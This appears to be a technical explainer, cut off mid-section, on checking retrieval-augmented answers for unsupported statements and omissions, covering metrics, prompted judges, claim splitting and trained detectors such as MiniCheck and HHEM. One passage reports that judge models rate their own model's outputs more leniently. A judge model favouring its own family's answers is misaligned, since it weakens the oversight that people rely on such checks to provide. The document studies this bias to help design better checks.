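# Checking retrieval-augmented answers for unsupported statements and omissions

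## What does the checking stage look for?

Before an answer goes out, the checking stage looks for statements that the source documents don't support and for omissions of information the reader needed. Both faults can occur in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions from a chosen set of documents, such as a company's policies or a clinic's treatment guidelines, rather than from its training alone. Researchers introduced RAG under that name in 2020, and it is now a common way to build assistants over private or changing information. It reduces invented answers but doesn't eliminate them, and a model can make either error even with the correct page in its input.

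A customer might ask the assistant on an online shop's website how refunds work. A search component, the retriever, compares the question with passages from the shop's documents and picks the closest matches, usually by turning both into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. These passages are the context. The system puts the question and context into one prompt, normally with an instruction to answer only from the context, and a language model, the generator, writes an answer. A checker then compares the answer with the context. The system sends the answer to the customer if it passes, and otherwise has to do something else, such as rewrite it, refuse to answer or try again.

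Suppose the context is this line:

> Refunds within 30 days with a receipt; sale items excluded.

And suppose the generator writes:

> You can get a refund within 60 days, paid within five working days.

| Text | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "You can get a refund" | The context offers refunds | Supported |
| "within 60 days" | The context gives 30 days | Contradiction |
| "paid within five working days" | The context has nothing on payment times | Baseless addition |
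| "with a receipt" (context only) | Missing from the answer | Omission |
| "sale items excluded" (context only) | Missing from the answer | Omission |

These faults would not stand out to the customer, because the answer is short, fluent and plausible. Someone who tries to return a sale jacket on day 45 without a receipt will discover most of them.

### Why the right documents are not enough

Sometimes the retriever causes a bad answer by fetching last year's policy or a page about something else. In the refund example, though, the correct line was in the prompt and the generator still produced "60". *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) groups generation failures under three causes. The context may be noisy, with the useful passage among irrelevant ones. It may conflict with what the model learned in training (its parametric knowledge). Or the model may make too little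 use of the context.

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examined one model, Llama-2-7B-chat, to see what differs internally when the retrieved text is right but the answer is wrong. Attention heads carry information from earlier text, including the context, to the word the model is about to write, and some of them mostly copy. Feed-forward layers behave more like a store of what the model learned in training. The researchers scored each attention head by how closely the new word matched the context words that the head attended to most, and 1,006 of the 1,024 heads scored higher on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers added more stored knowledge when the answer was hallucinated.

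This evidence is correlational, so the team also intervened on the model. They added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the feed-forward layers in question, which disturbed the model's predictions on truthful answers significantly more than doing the same to other components. The copying heads sometimes attended to the wrong place, but more often they picked up the right information and the model lost it later in generation. Llama-2-7B is a small model from 2023, so it is unclear how much of this account applies to current models.

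Models still hallucinate even when given the correct context, though how often depends heavily on the set-up. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical RAG system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports a test in which each generator received the correct context for 2,989 questions. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters hallucinated in 0.97% to 3.71% of its answers, depending on the prompt. Gemma 4, a small model built to run on the device, did about as well. Its predecessor, Gemma 3n, hallucinated roughly twice as often as Gemma 4.

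Questions that the documents cannot answer are harder. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) generated documents from templates and a database of made-up facts, so scoring needed no human or model judge. Some questions were about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details missing from a particular document. Of 35 models with downloadable weights, the best invented answers to 1.19% of these questions when the documents ran to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested exceeded 10%. Finding facts and not inventing them were also separate abilities. Qwen3 235B-A22B answered about 90% of all questions correctly at 32,000 tokens but still invented answers to more than 20% of the unanswerable ones.

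### Unsupported statements and omissions

An unsupported statement, usually called a "hallucination", is one that the context contradicts or does not contain. People also use "hallucination" for any false output from a model, but a checker with access only to the context can test only whether the context supports a statement.

In *RAGTruth*, a collection of RAG answers with human annotations, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) call the two kinds conflict and baseless information, and split each into evident and subtle cases. For example, if the data on a restaurant lists takeout and the answer offers takeout and delivery, the delivery is an evident baseless addition. If a recipe has the cook stir in onions and the answer mentions "cooked onions", the word "cooked" is a subtle one. The annotators also count it as baseless to answer that a restaurant has no outdoor seating when the data has no value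 for that field, because a missing value doesn't show that there is none.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, don't count paraphrase, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as unsupported. For example, an assistant that tells the customer "you can't return that jacket, it was in the sale" has added nothing to the refund policy. The cooked onions are a borderline case, because many cooks would infer them.

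The older names for the two kinds are intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, but papers define these terms differently. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), intrinsic means that the output contradicts the source, and extrinsic means that the output cannot be verified from the source. If an article reports that the US regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary saying the regulator rejected it contains an intrinsic hallucination, while a summary that adds Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use "intrinsic" for material that either contradicts the source or is absent from it, and "extrinsic" for material inconsistent with the training data. The terms "contradiction" and "baseless addition" avoid this ambiguity.

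The distinction matters because a checker can be good at detecting one kind and poor at detecting the other. The detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) found 76% of evident and 83% of subtle baseless text, but only 16% of evident and 18% of subtle contradictions. The paper conjectures that baseless text often brings in information found nowhere in the input, so the model's internal representation of it looks distinctive. A contradiction can be much less conspicuous. The one in the refund answer is a single wrong number in a phrase that otherwise matches the context.

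An omission is information in the context that the question calls for and the answer leaves out. If the refund answer is corrected to "You can get a refund within 30 days", every word has support, but the customer still doesn't know about the receipt or the sale items. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for answers based on a supplied document, gives a more extreme example. A user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the answer is that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. This answer contains no unsupported statements but is useless to the user. The benchmark disqualifies answers that do not sufficiently address the request, because a model could otherwise earn a high score by writing very little.

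Whether something counts as an omission, unlike a contradiction, depends on the question. If the customer had asked only "How many days do I have?", leaving out the receipt would be a smaller fault, or perhaps none. Avoiding one fault can also make the other more likely. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored answers to questions about images separately for covering the essential facts and for avoiding contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essentials in 67.7% of answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8%, while GPT-5 covered the essentials in 59.9% and avoided contradictions in 64.7%.

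Support is also different from truth. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The Games did take place in Paris, but a checker should flag the answer because the document doesn't support it. Likewise, the shop may really pay refunds in five working days, but that claim is still unsupported if the retrieved text doesn't back it up.

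### The levels of a verdict

A checker can judge a whole answer, a sentence, a claim or a span of words. Judged as a whole answer, the refund example fails. Jacovi and colleagues count an entire response as inaccurate if it contains even one ungrounded claim that carries information. This rule suits a system that only has to decide whether to send the answer, but it penalises long answers, which have more places to go wrong. In an extreme case from *MAM-AI*, the large Qwen model hallucinated in 0.97% of answers by one count, the lowest rate of the generators tested, but in 96% by a second, calibrated estimate, the highest rate. The paper attributes the high estimate to the model's wordiness.

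Verdicts on individual sentences locate problems more precisely, but they don't help here because the refund answer is a single sentence with one supported part and two unsupported ones. It helps to split the answer into claims, which are single factual statements small enough to check alone. This answer has three: refunds are available, the limit is 60 days, and payment takes at most five working days. The context supports the first, contradicts the second and doesn't include the third. Splitting adds a step that can itself go wrong. For example, "The limit is 60 days" means little if the splitter leaves out that the limit applies to refunds.

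A span verdict marks the exact words at fault, which in the refund answer are "60 days" and "paid within five working days". This is the most useful form for anyone who has to repair the answer, and the hardest to agree on. Two annotators working on the RAGTruth answers agreed 91.8% of the time about whole responses and 78.8% of the time about spans. Scoring usually goes by characters, so longer spans count for more. The two faulty spans in the refund answer contain 7 and 29 characters. A checker that marks only the payment promise finds 29 of the 36 faulty characters, or 81%, but misses the wrong deadline, which is more likely to cost the customer money.

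Omissions don't fit neatly into any of these levels. A checker can mark a whole answer as incomplete, but the answer has no words in it to flag. The missing information is in the retrieved context, so the checker has to start from that context and the question.

### Measuring a checker

Researchers measure a checker by running it on answers that people have already labelled and counting where its results differ from the labels. In the invented example below, 40 of 200 answers contain at least one unsupported statement. "Unsupported" is the positive class, just as a positive medical test means that the test found the disease.

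| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answer | 32 | 8 (misses) | 40 |
| Supported answer | 16 (false alarms) | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

Recall is the share of unsupported answers that the checker flags (32 of 40, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are unsupported (32 of 48, or 67%). The false-alarm rate is the share of supported answers that the checker flags (16 of 160, or 10%). Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 16 mistakes, but they divide by different totals.

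F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 73%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a checker cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything when few of the answers are unsupported.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 176 of 200, or 88%. This overstates how well the checker performs, because one that never flagged anything would score 80%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on supported and unsupported answers. The checker catches 80% of unsupported answers and passes 90% of supported ones, so its balanced accuracy is 85%, compared with 50% for a checker that never flags anything.

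Many checkers produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the pass mark, the score at which the verdict changes. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without fixing a pass mark. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible pass mark. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen supported one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two unsupported answers have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three supported answers have 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the unsupported answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

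Some of these figures change with the generator even when the checker stays the same. If the generator makes unsupported statements in only 2% of its answers, 1,000 answers include 20 unsupported ones. The same checker catches 16 of them and raises 98 false alarms among the other 980. Recall, the false-alarm rate and balanced accuracy do not change, but precision drops from 67% to 14% and F1 from 73% to 24%. Precision measured on a test set with many errors is therefore a poor guide to the checker's precision on a more reliable generator.

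The choice of positive class matters about as much. If "supported" were the positive class in the table of 200 answers, the same verdicts would give an F1 of 92%. The FACTS benchmarks use this convention. When Cheng and colleagues compared one of their judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human ratings of 320 responses, its F1 was 84.5% for the grounded class and 46.2% for the ungrounded one. When "grounded" is the positive class, a "false positive" is a miss, meaning an ungrounded answer that the judge accepted.

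## How does a prompted language model check an answer?

A prompted judge is a general language model given written instructions to compare an answer with its context. It isn't trained for the task, so its designers can only choose how much of the answer it judges at a time and what it has to write while judging. The refund answer from the previous section ("You can get a refund within 60 days, paid within five working days") shows how the main designs differ.

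### One verdict on the whole answer

The simplest design calls the judge once, giving it the customer's question, the line of policy and the answer. The judge returns "Accurate" or "Inaccurate", and in this example it should return "Inaccurate".

Jacovi and colleagues tried a prompt of this kind on 402 responses that people had labelled. It missed 73% of the inaccurate responses with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, 94% with GPT-4o and 95% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are 2024 models, and the responses were long. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives a plausible reason for such misses, that correct text obscures an isolated error within it.

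The verdict can also be a number. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the probabilities at the point where the verdict is due:

score = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

P(Yes) is the total probability of all tokens that count as a yes, such as "Yes" and "YES", and P(No) works the same way. If the judge gives the refund answer 0.12 for yes, 0.48 for no and 0.40 for everything else, the score is 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.48), or 0.20. Scores like this can rank rejected answers, which a bare "No" can't do. The method needs access to the token probabilities, and some commercial services return them only for the 20 most likely tokens.

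The score describes only how the model would continue this particular prompt, not how often such verdicts are right. A score of 0.20 would mean a 20% chance that the answer is supported only if the judge were calibrated, so that about 20% of all answers scoring 0.20 turned out to be supported. Asking for "Supported" instead of "Yes" can change the score of the same answer. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the verdict mostly follows from that text, so the score can be close to 0 or 1 even when the reasoning is wrong.

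*HalluScan* (2026) measured the average gap between detectors' probabilities and the observed frequencies. The gap was 0.392 for a prompted judge and 0.083 for the best-calibrated method. The judge also ranked answers poorly, so it may have been unusually weak. But the method that ranked answers second best had a gap of 0.372, so a score can be useful for sorting answers and still be badly wrong as a probability.

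### Checking claim by claim

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularised splitting an answer into claims before checking it. They were scoring biographies written by language models, and 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so they broke each biography into claims, which they called "atomic facts", and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. To check a fact automatically, they gave a model the relevant passages, the fact and the question "True or False?", then compared the probabilities of "True" and "False".

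Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, adapted the idea to RAG, with the retrieved context as the only source. Their faithfulness check uses two prompts and some arithmetic:

| Step | Input | Output for the refund answer |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Question and answer | "Refunds are available." "The limit for a refund is 60 days." "Refunds are paid within five working days." |
| Verify | Context and the three statements | A short explanation and a verdict for each: Yes, No, No |
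| Score | The three verdicts | 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33 |

The score is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. Es and colleagues tested it on 50 questions about Wikipedia pages. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one answer using the page and one without it. Human annotators preferred the answer with the higher score in 95% of pairs. When ChatGPT was instead asked to rate each answer out of ten, its ratings matched the annotators' choices in 72% of pairs, with ties broken at random. This was a fairly easy test, because an answer written without the page is likely to differ from the page in obvious ways.

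The supported share gives every claim equal weight. If the refund answer also said that the shop sells goods and that some of them are on sale, its score would rise from 1/3 to 3/5 with both errors still in place. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites evidence that trivial claims inflate such scores. The share is reasonable for comparing two systems over many answers, but rejecting an answer if any claim fails is a safer way to decide whether to send it.

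### Asking for reasons and quotations

A judge can also be made to show its evidence. In one of the prompts that Jacovi and colleagues tested, the judge goes through the response sentence by sentence. It labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support (a greeting, for example), gives a reason, and copies out the excerpt that supports or contradicts it. For the refund answer, it would return something like this:

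| Field | Output |
|---|---|
| Sentence | "You can get a refund within 60 days, paid within five working days." |
| Label | Contradictory |
| Reason | The policy gives 30 days, not 60. |
| Excerpt | "Refunds within 30 days with a receipt" |

The single label hides the baseless payment promise. The order of the fields also matters because a language model writes from left to right. A reason written after a label can't influence that label, though it does come before any verdict on the whole response.

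The table below gives the share of inaccurate responses that each judge missed, followed by the share of accurate responses that it flagged.

| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the response | 73% / 7% | 95% / 4% | 94% / 1% |
| List and label the sentences, then give a verdict | 45% / 11% | 87% / 1% | 87% / 3% |
| A separate call for each span | 21% / 22% | 79% / 10% | 65% / 10% |
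| Labels with reasons and excerpts | 34% / 35% | 56% / 5% | 32% / 17% |
| The same, then a second check of each sentence | 26% / 49% | 37% / 21% | 18% / 39% |

Every way of breaking up the response reduced misses but usually increased false alarms. The second check increased false alarms the most. It showed the judge only the sentence and the excerpt from the first pass, so a sentence that depended on the rest of the document could easily look unsupported.

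Datadog, a company that sells software monitoring, puts the quotations first. Biswas and Vernier, in *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, describe a judge that lists every disagreement between context and answer, quoting both texts and then naming the type of disagreement. For the refund answer, the list would have two entries:

| From the context | From the answer | Type |
|---|---|---|
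| "Refunds within 30 days" | "within 60 days" | Contradiction |
| "Refunds within 30 days with a receipt" | "paid within five working days" | Unsupported |

The judge can also label an entry "agreement", which lets it withdraw a fault it has started to report if the two quotations it copies show that the texts agree.

Datadog's checker calls a language model twice because a strict output format can interfere with reasoning. To guarantee a format, the software sets the probability of every token that would break it to zero, so the model may write something different from what it otherwise would have. The first call therefore has no format restrictions. The second call uses a smaller model to put the result into fixed fields, and ordinary code reads those fields and makes the decision.

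On RAGTruth, a set of human-annotated RAG answers, Datadog's method had 79% precision and 83% recall with GPT-4o. Another company's prompt had 91% precision and 68% recall with the same model. On HaluBench, where many of the faulty answers were made by having a model alter correct ones, Datadog's F1 was 84% and the other prompt's was 86%. Biswas and Vernier changed the wording, the list and the number of calls together, so the results don't show which change helped.

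A judge can give the wrong verdict even when it has the evidence it needs. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traced the 62 errors a checker made on claims for which evidence existed. In 56 of them, the judge had the complete evidence, and its most common mistake was declining to decide.

### How splitting goes wrong

Splitting an answer into claims can damage a claim before it is checked. The simplest case is a pronoun separated from the name it refers to. *CREDENCE* (2026) splits a sentence about Albert Einstein's work and gets "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", then uses a repair step to put the name back.

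Lost qualifiers are harder to notice. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example of a sentence that gives France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. A splitter may reduce this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", which a document giving the total population would contradict even though the original sentence was right. But if all the qualifiers stay in one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim fail. *TriQua* keeps a core statement with a list of qualifiers attached, and marks each part separately.

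It is often hard to tell in advance whether a claim has lost too much context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes testing this by restoring the missing context and seeing whether the verdict changes.

A splitter can also correct the error that the judge was supposed to find. If its prompt includes the refund policy, it may write "30 days" where the answer said "60 days". Withholding the context from the splitter is one remedy. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* instead has the splitter copy claims word for word, but this leaves pronouns such as "he" and "it" unresolved.

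If a splitter leaves two facts in one claim, the judge may approve the whole claim because one of them matches the evidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this repeatedly among its own system's errors.

Some claims are supported only by two passages together. Suppose one page of the shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days with a receipt, and another says that a bank statement counts as a receipt. The two pages support the claim "You can get a refund within 30 days with a bank statement", but a judge that compares the claim with one page at a time will flag it as unsupported.

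Current models split straightforward text into claims quite well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand. One claim misstated the response, 13 (3.2%) made no sense on their own, and three others had been left out. That is almost one unclear claim per response, which matters if a single failed claim is enough to reject an answer.

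Whether splitting improves the final verdict depends on the checker and the length of the text. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) compared several splitting methods and checkers. On single claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitter raised a weak checker's balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9% but lowered a stronger one's from 80.0% to 71.1%. On longer chatbot responses, it lowered GPT-4o mini's from 65.3% to 57.9%. Having a model find and repair splitting errors raised this to 67.0%. Hu, Long and Wang retrieved new evidence for each claim, so retrieval may have caused some of the losses, which isn't a factor when the context is fixed.

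But splitting short texts into smaller claims doesn't reliably improve accuracy, even when the evidence is fixed. When Liu and colleagues supplied the evidence, a large Qwen model had an F1 of 86.2% when it judged claims whole and between 81.1% and 85.9% when it judged them after splitting. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's performance and raised the cost to two to four times as much. *FaithLens* (2025) found that splitting somewhat improved its own detector, with a similar increase in cost.

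These results are consistent with the FACTS results if answer length explains the difference. A capable judge can check a one-sentence refund answer without splitting it, but is more likely to miss an error in a page-long answer. Splitting a short answer may still help locate the error.

### RT4CHART, a recent claim-by-claim design

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses several of these problems. Its splitter works sentence by sentence, keeps negations, quantities, dates and hedges, and is not given the context. The judge then compares each claim with overlapping windows of the context, which are 25 sentences long in the main tests. If any window contradicts the claim, that determines the label. Otherwise, support in any window does. If no window contradicts or supports the claim, it is provisionally labelled "not in context".

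A second pass compares each claim with the whole context, using the first result only as a hint about where to look. It can find support that is spread across several passages, which the first pass can miss. In the paper's example, the claim is that verified new users can get one seven-day extension of a free trial. One sentence of the policy limits extensions to the trial plan, another limits them to verified new users, and a third sets the length at seven days. With two-sentence windows, the first pass labels the claim "not in context", and the second pass changes the label to supported.

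For each claim, the output gives a label, the words in the answer that make the claim, and the context sentences that support or contradict it. For the refund answer, the output would show the 30-day line as evidence against the "60 days" claim, and no evidence for or against the payment claim. If any claim fails the check, the whole answer fails.

Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge and tested on two re-annotated versions of RAGTruth:

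| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 | Best F1 of four other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ (408 answers) | 84.5% | 71.8% | 77.6% | 42.4% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance (2,675 answers) | 78.1% | 92.0% | 84.5% | 72.4% |

Most of the large lead on RAGTruth++ comes from using a prompted general model at all. A single direct prompt to GPT-4o mini scored 72.7% there, and the claim-by-claim procedure adds about five points. The procedure helped far more with marking the faulty words, where its F1 was 40.4%, against 8.1% for the direct prompt. The whole-context pass raised recall on RAGTruth++ from 65.5% to 71.8% but left F1 on RAGTruth-Enhance unchanged.

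The labels in RAGTruth-Enhance may also contain errors. A language model compared its own judgments with the original annotations, and the researchers reviewed only the disagreements. Faults that both the model and the original annotators missed would have stayed unlabelled, although in a spot check of 70 unreviewed answers, over 98% were correctly labelled.

The evidence that RT4CHART returns is useful but imprecise. For the contradictions it detected correctly, its quoted passages matched the annotators' with an F1 of 54.8%. RT4CHART can also miss changes in certainty, such as when "may" in the context becomes "will" in the answer, and it tends to flag good answers when the context repeats or contradicts itself.

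### What changing the prompt does

The definition of "supported" probably matters most. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a faithfulness score that penalises only contradictions. Systems with retrieved documents scored about 0.90, while a model with no documents scored 0.978 because there was nothing for it to contradict. The promise of payment within five working days would also pass under this definition. Datadog lets customers choose whether to flag unsupported claims or only contradictions, and a shop that wants its assistant to stick to the policy needs to flag both.

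Stricter instructions can reduce misses considerably. Jacovi and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt with labels and excerpts. The stricter one required the excerpt to support the sentence fully, told the judge to treat the sentence as unsupported unless the evidence was indisputable, and included an example of a baseless sentence. It cut misses by 13 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and by 21 for GPT-4o, while false alarms rose by one to six points. The example and the wording changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

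A prompt change that improves one judge model can make another much worse. Cheng and colleagues slightly changed the FACTS prompt and tested both versions on 320 responses. Their figures imply that GPT-5's miss rate fell from 72% to 32%, while its false alarm rate rose from 7% to 27%. The same change raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's miss rate from 66% to 90%. Anyone who replaces the judge model therefore needs to retest even an unchanged prompt.

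Some prompts ask for a severity level. In the FACTS check for responses that don't address the request, each judge reports no issues, minor issues or major issues, and only major ones can disqualify a response. This keeps small faults from disqualifying good answers, but the judge must also distinguish minor issues from major ones. A judge given only the wording might treat "60 days" in place of "30 days" as a minor error. Jacovi and colleagues didn't compare the scale with a plain yes or no, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

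### Several judges, and judges of their own family

Using several judges can cancel out some mistakes. If three judges each miss 20% of unsupported answers and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote misses 10.4%. If all three miss the same answers, the vote still misses 20%. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) assumes independence in its guarantees about majority votes, but mistakes from repeated calls to one model may not be independent. The FACTS check for unresponsive answers uses a stricter voting rule and disqualifies a response only when all three judges agree. This is meant to limit false alarms, but it also lets more unresponsive answers through.

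Another reason the FACTS benchmarks use judges from different companies is that models tend to be lenient towards their own writing. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rated their own model's outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Part of this gap could reflect real differences in quality, and the gap is small compared with the differences in strictness between judges. On the public half of the benchmark, GPT-4o accepted 71.7% of its own responses, while Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 86.7% of the same responses.

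A benchmark can average out self-preference, but a RAG system usually has one generator and one judge. If both are the same model, any leniency applies to every answer it checks, and the judge may misread a passage in the same way as the generator. A judge from another family is a sensible default if it does at least as well on labelled answers from that generator. Using Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge GPT-4o's responses, for example, would have avoided self-preference but made the check much more lenient.

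## How is a detector trained to find unsupported statements?

A trained detector learns what counts as "supported" from labelled examples, whereas a prompted judge relies on written instructions. During training, software repeatedly compares the detector's output with each example's label and adjusts the detector's weights to reduce the error. The finished detector is often much smaller than a general language model, so it costs less to run, but it reproduces mistakes and biases in the labels.

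### Entailment models and the first document checks

Detectors grew out of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. With the refund policy as the premise, "Refunds are available" is labelled entailment because it follows from the policy. "The limit for a refund is 60 days" is labelled contradiction, and "Refunds are paid within five working days" is labelled neutral, which corresponds to a baseless addition. The order of the texts matters. In an example from Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, "I visited the United States" follows from "I visited Iowa", but not the other way round.

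Large sets of sentence pairs with NLI labels already existed, so researchers tried checking summaries against documents with models trained on those pairs. In one early test, off-the-shelf models were right 52% of the time on a yes-or-no question. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attributed the problem to document length, because the models had been trained mostly on single sentences and failed on documents of 50 sentences or more.

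In their main example, a document of four sentences doesn't support the last sentence of its summary. When an NLI model read the whole document and the whole summary together, it gave a 0.91 probability of entailment. SummaC runs the model on every pair of sentences instead:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
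| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simplest version of SummaC averages the summary sentences' highest scores, which gives 0.67. A pass mark of 0.5 would let the summary through, even though the unsupported sentence scores only 0.04. Another version replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the whole column of scores. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets, five points above earlier methods. Neither version can combine evidence from two document sentences when a claim needs both.

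AlignScore, from 2023, works with longer passages. It splits the context into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each sentence of the answer against every chunk, and averages the sentences' highest scores. Its developers converted datasets from seven language tasks, including question answering and paraphrase, into 4.7 million labelled pairs of texts. Some of the conversions introduced errors. For example, the developers produced wrong answers by having a model predict answers hidden from it, but many of the predictions were right or nearly right and were still labelled wrong.

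Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, removed such examples and trained a better model on about a tenth of the data. They also found that AlignScore was unreliable on names and numbers. It gave 0.965 to a claim that misspelled Marie Louise as "Mari Louze", and 0.02 to a correct claim that had "2000 ft" where the context had "2,000 ft". This is a serious weakness in a checker that has to notice when an answer says 60 days instead of 30. To correct it, they added training examples with altered names and numbers.

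### Four designs

Later detectors differ most visibly in what they return. *MiniCheck* and Vectara's HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) give one score to a pair of texts. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) is a language model trained to write its reasons and then a verdict. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) is a model trained to score every token of the answer.

| | MiniCheck | HHEM-2.1-Open | Lynx | LettuceDetect |
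|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One document and one sentence | Context and answer | Question, context and answer | Context, question and answer |
| Output | Score from 0 to 1 | Score from 0 to 1 | Reasons, then PASS or FAIL | Score for each answer token |
| Parameters | 770 million (largest original version) | About 100 million | 8 or 70 billion | 150 or 396 million |
| Base model | Flan-T5 | Flan-T5 | Llama 3 | ModernBERT |
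| Training data | 14,000 synthetic and 21,000 NLI examples | NLI, fact-checking and paraphrase data (version 1.0) | 2,400 examples, half with planted errors | RAGTruth's human-marked spans |
| Length | Training documents average under 200 words | No fixed limit | 8,000 tokens in training | 4,096 tokens |

### MiniCheck: documents with a missing fact

The MiniCheck researchers wanted a small model that would check every fact in a sentence and combine evidence from several places. Existing datasets had few examples that required this, so they used GPT-4 to build some. One of their methods starts from a claim written by a person. Applied to the refund policy, it would go like this:

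1. GPT-3.5 splits "You can get a refund within 30 days with a receipt" into two facts, the 30-day limit and the receipt.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the limit, these might be "Refunds are available during the trial period" and "The trial period lasts 30 days".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes the content of all four sentences. This document supports the claim.
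4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each with one of the four sentences left out. A document without the length of the trial period no longer supports the 30-day limit. GPT-4 also checks that the remaining information doesn't support the fact in some other way.
5. The researchers recombine the facts into every possible smaller claim and pair these with the documents. A claim with *n* facts gives 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so there are three here and 15 for a claim with four facts.

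Without the length of the trial period, the document still supports "You need a receipt for a refund", but not the claims that mention 30 days. Those claims therefore appear in the training data as both supported and unsupported, depending on the document, so a model can't do well by learning which claims sound doubtful.

These invented documents are rather artificial, so the researchers also used real ones. They cut each document into three parts and had GPT-4 summarise each part in one sentence. They then removed the document's sentences one at a time and labelled which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. They also checked the facts from each summary against the other two parts, which might support them less directly.

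Together the methods gave 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 from an existing NLI dataset, choosing ones that earlier NLI models had misclassified, and merged the labels "contradiction" and "neutral" into "unsupported". Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on the weights.

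Further training on the 14,000 synthetic examples alone raised AlignScore's average balanced accuracy on ten datasets from 70.4% to 72.7%, and the largest MiniCheck model reached 74.7%. But in nearly all of the unsupported synthetic examples, the evidence is absent. Few contain a contradiction, such as a context that gives 30 days and an answer that gives 60. MiniCheck's training on contradictions comes mainly from the older NLI data.

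### HHEM: one score for the whole answer

HHEM compares the context with the whole answer. Vectara trained the first version on NLI data, then on datasets for fact-checking and paraphrase. Its single output should be near 0 for unsupported text and near 1 for supported text. The open version 2.1 inserts both texts into a fixed question about whether the answer is true given the context. It has two outputs, for "hallucinated" and "consistent", and the score is the probability of "consistent".

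If the context gives Berlin as the capital of France, the model correctly scores the answer "Paris" at 0.01. It also gives 0.05 to a claim that reverses who was a fan of whom. But it gives "I am in United States" only 0.65 when the context is "I am in California", so a strict pass mark would reject some statements that obviously follow from the context.

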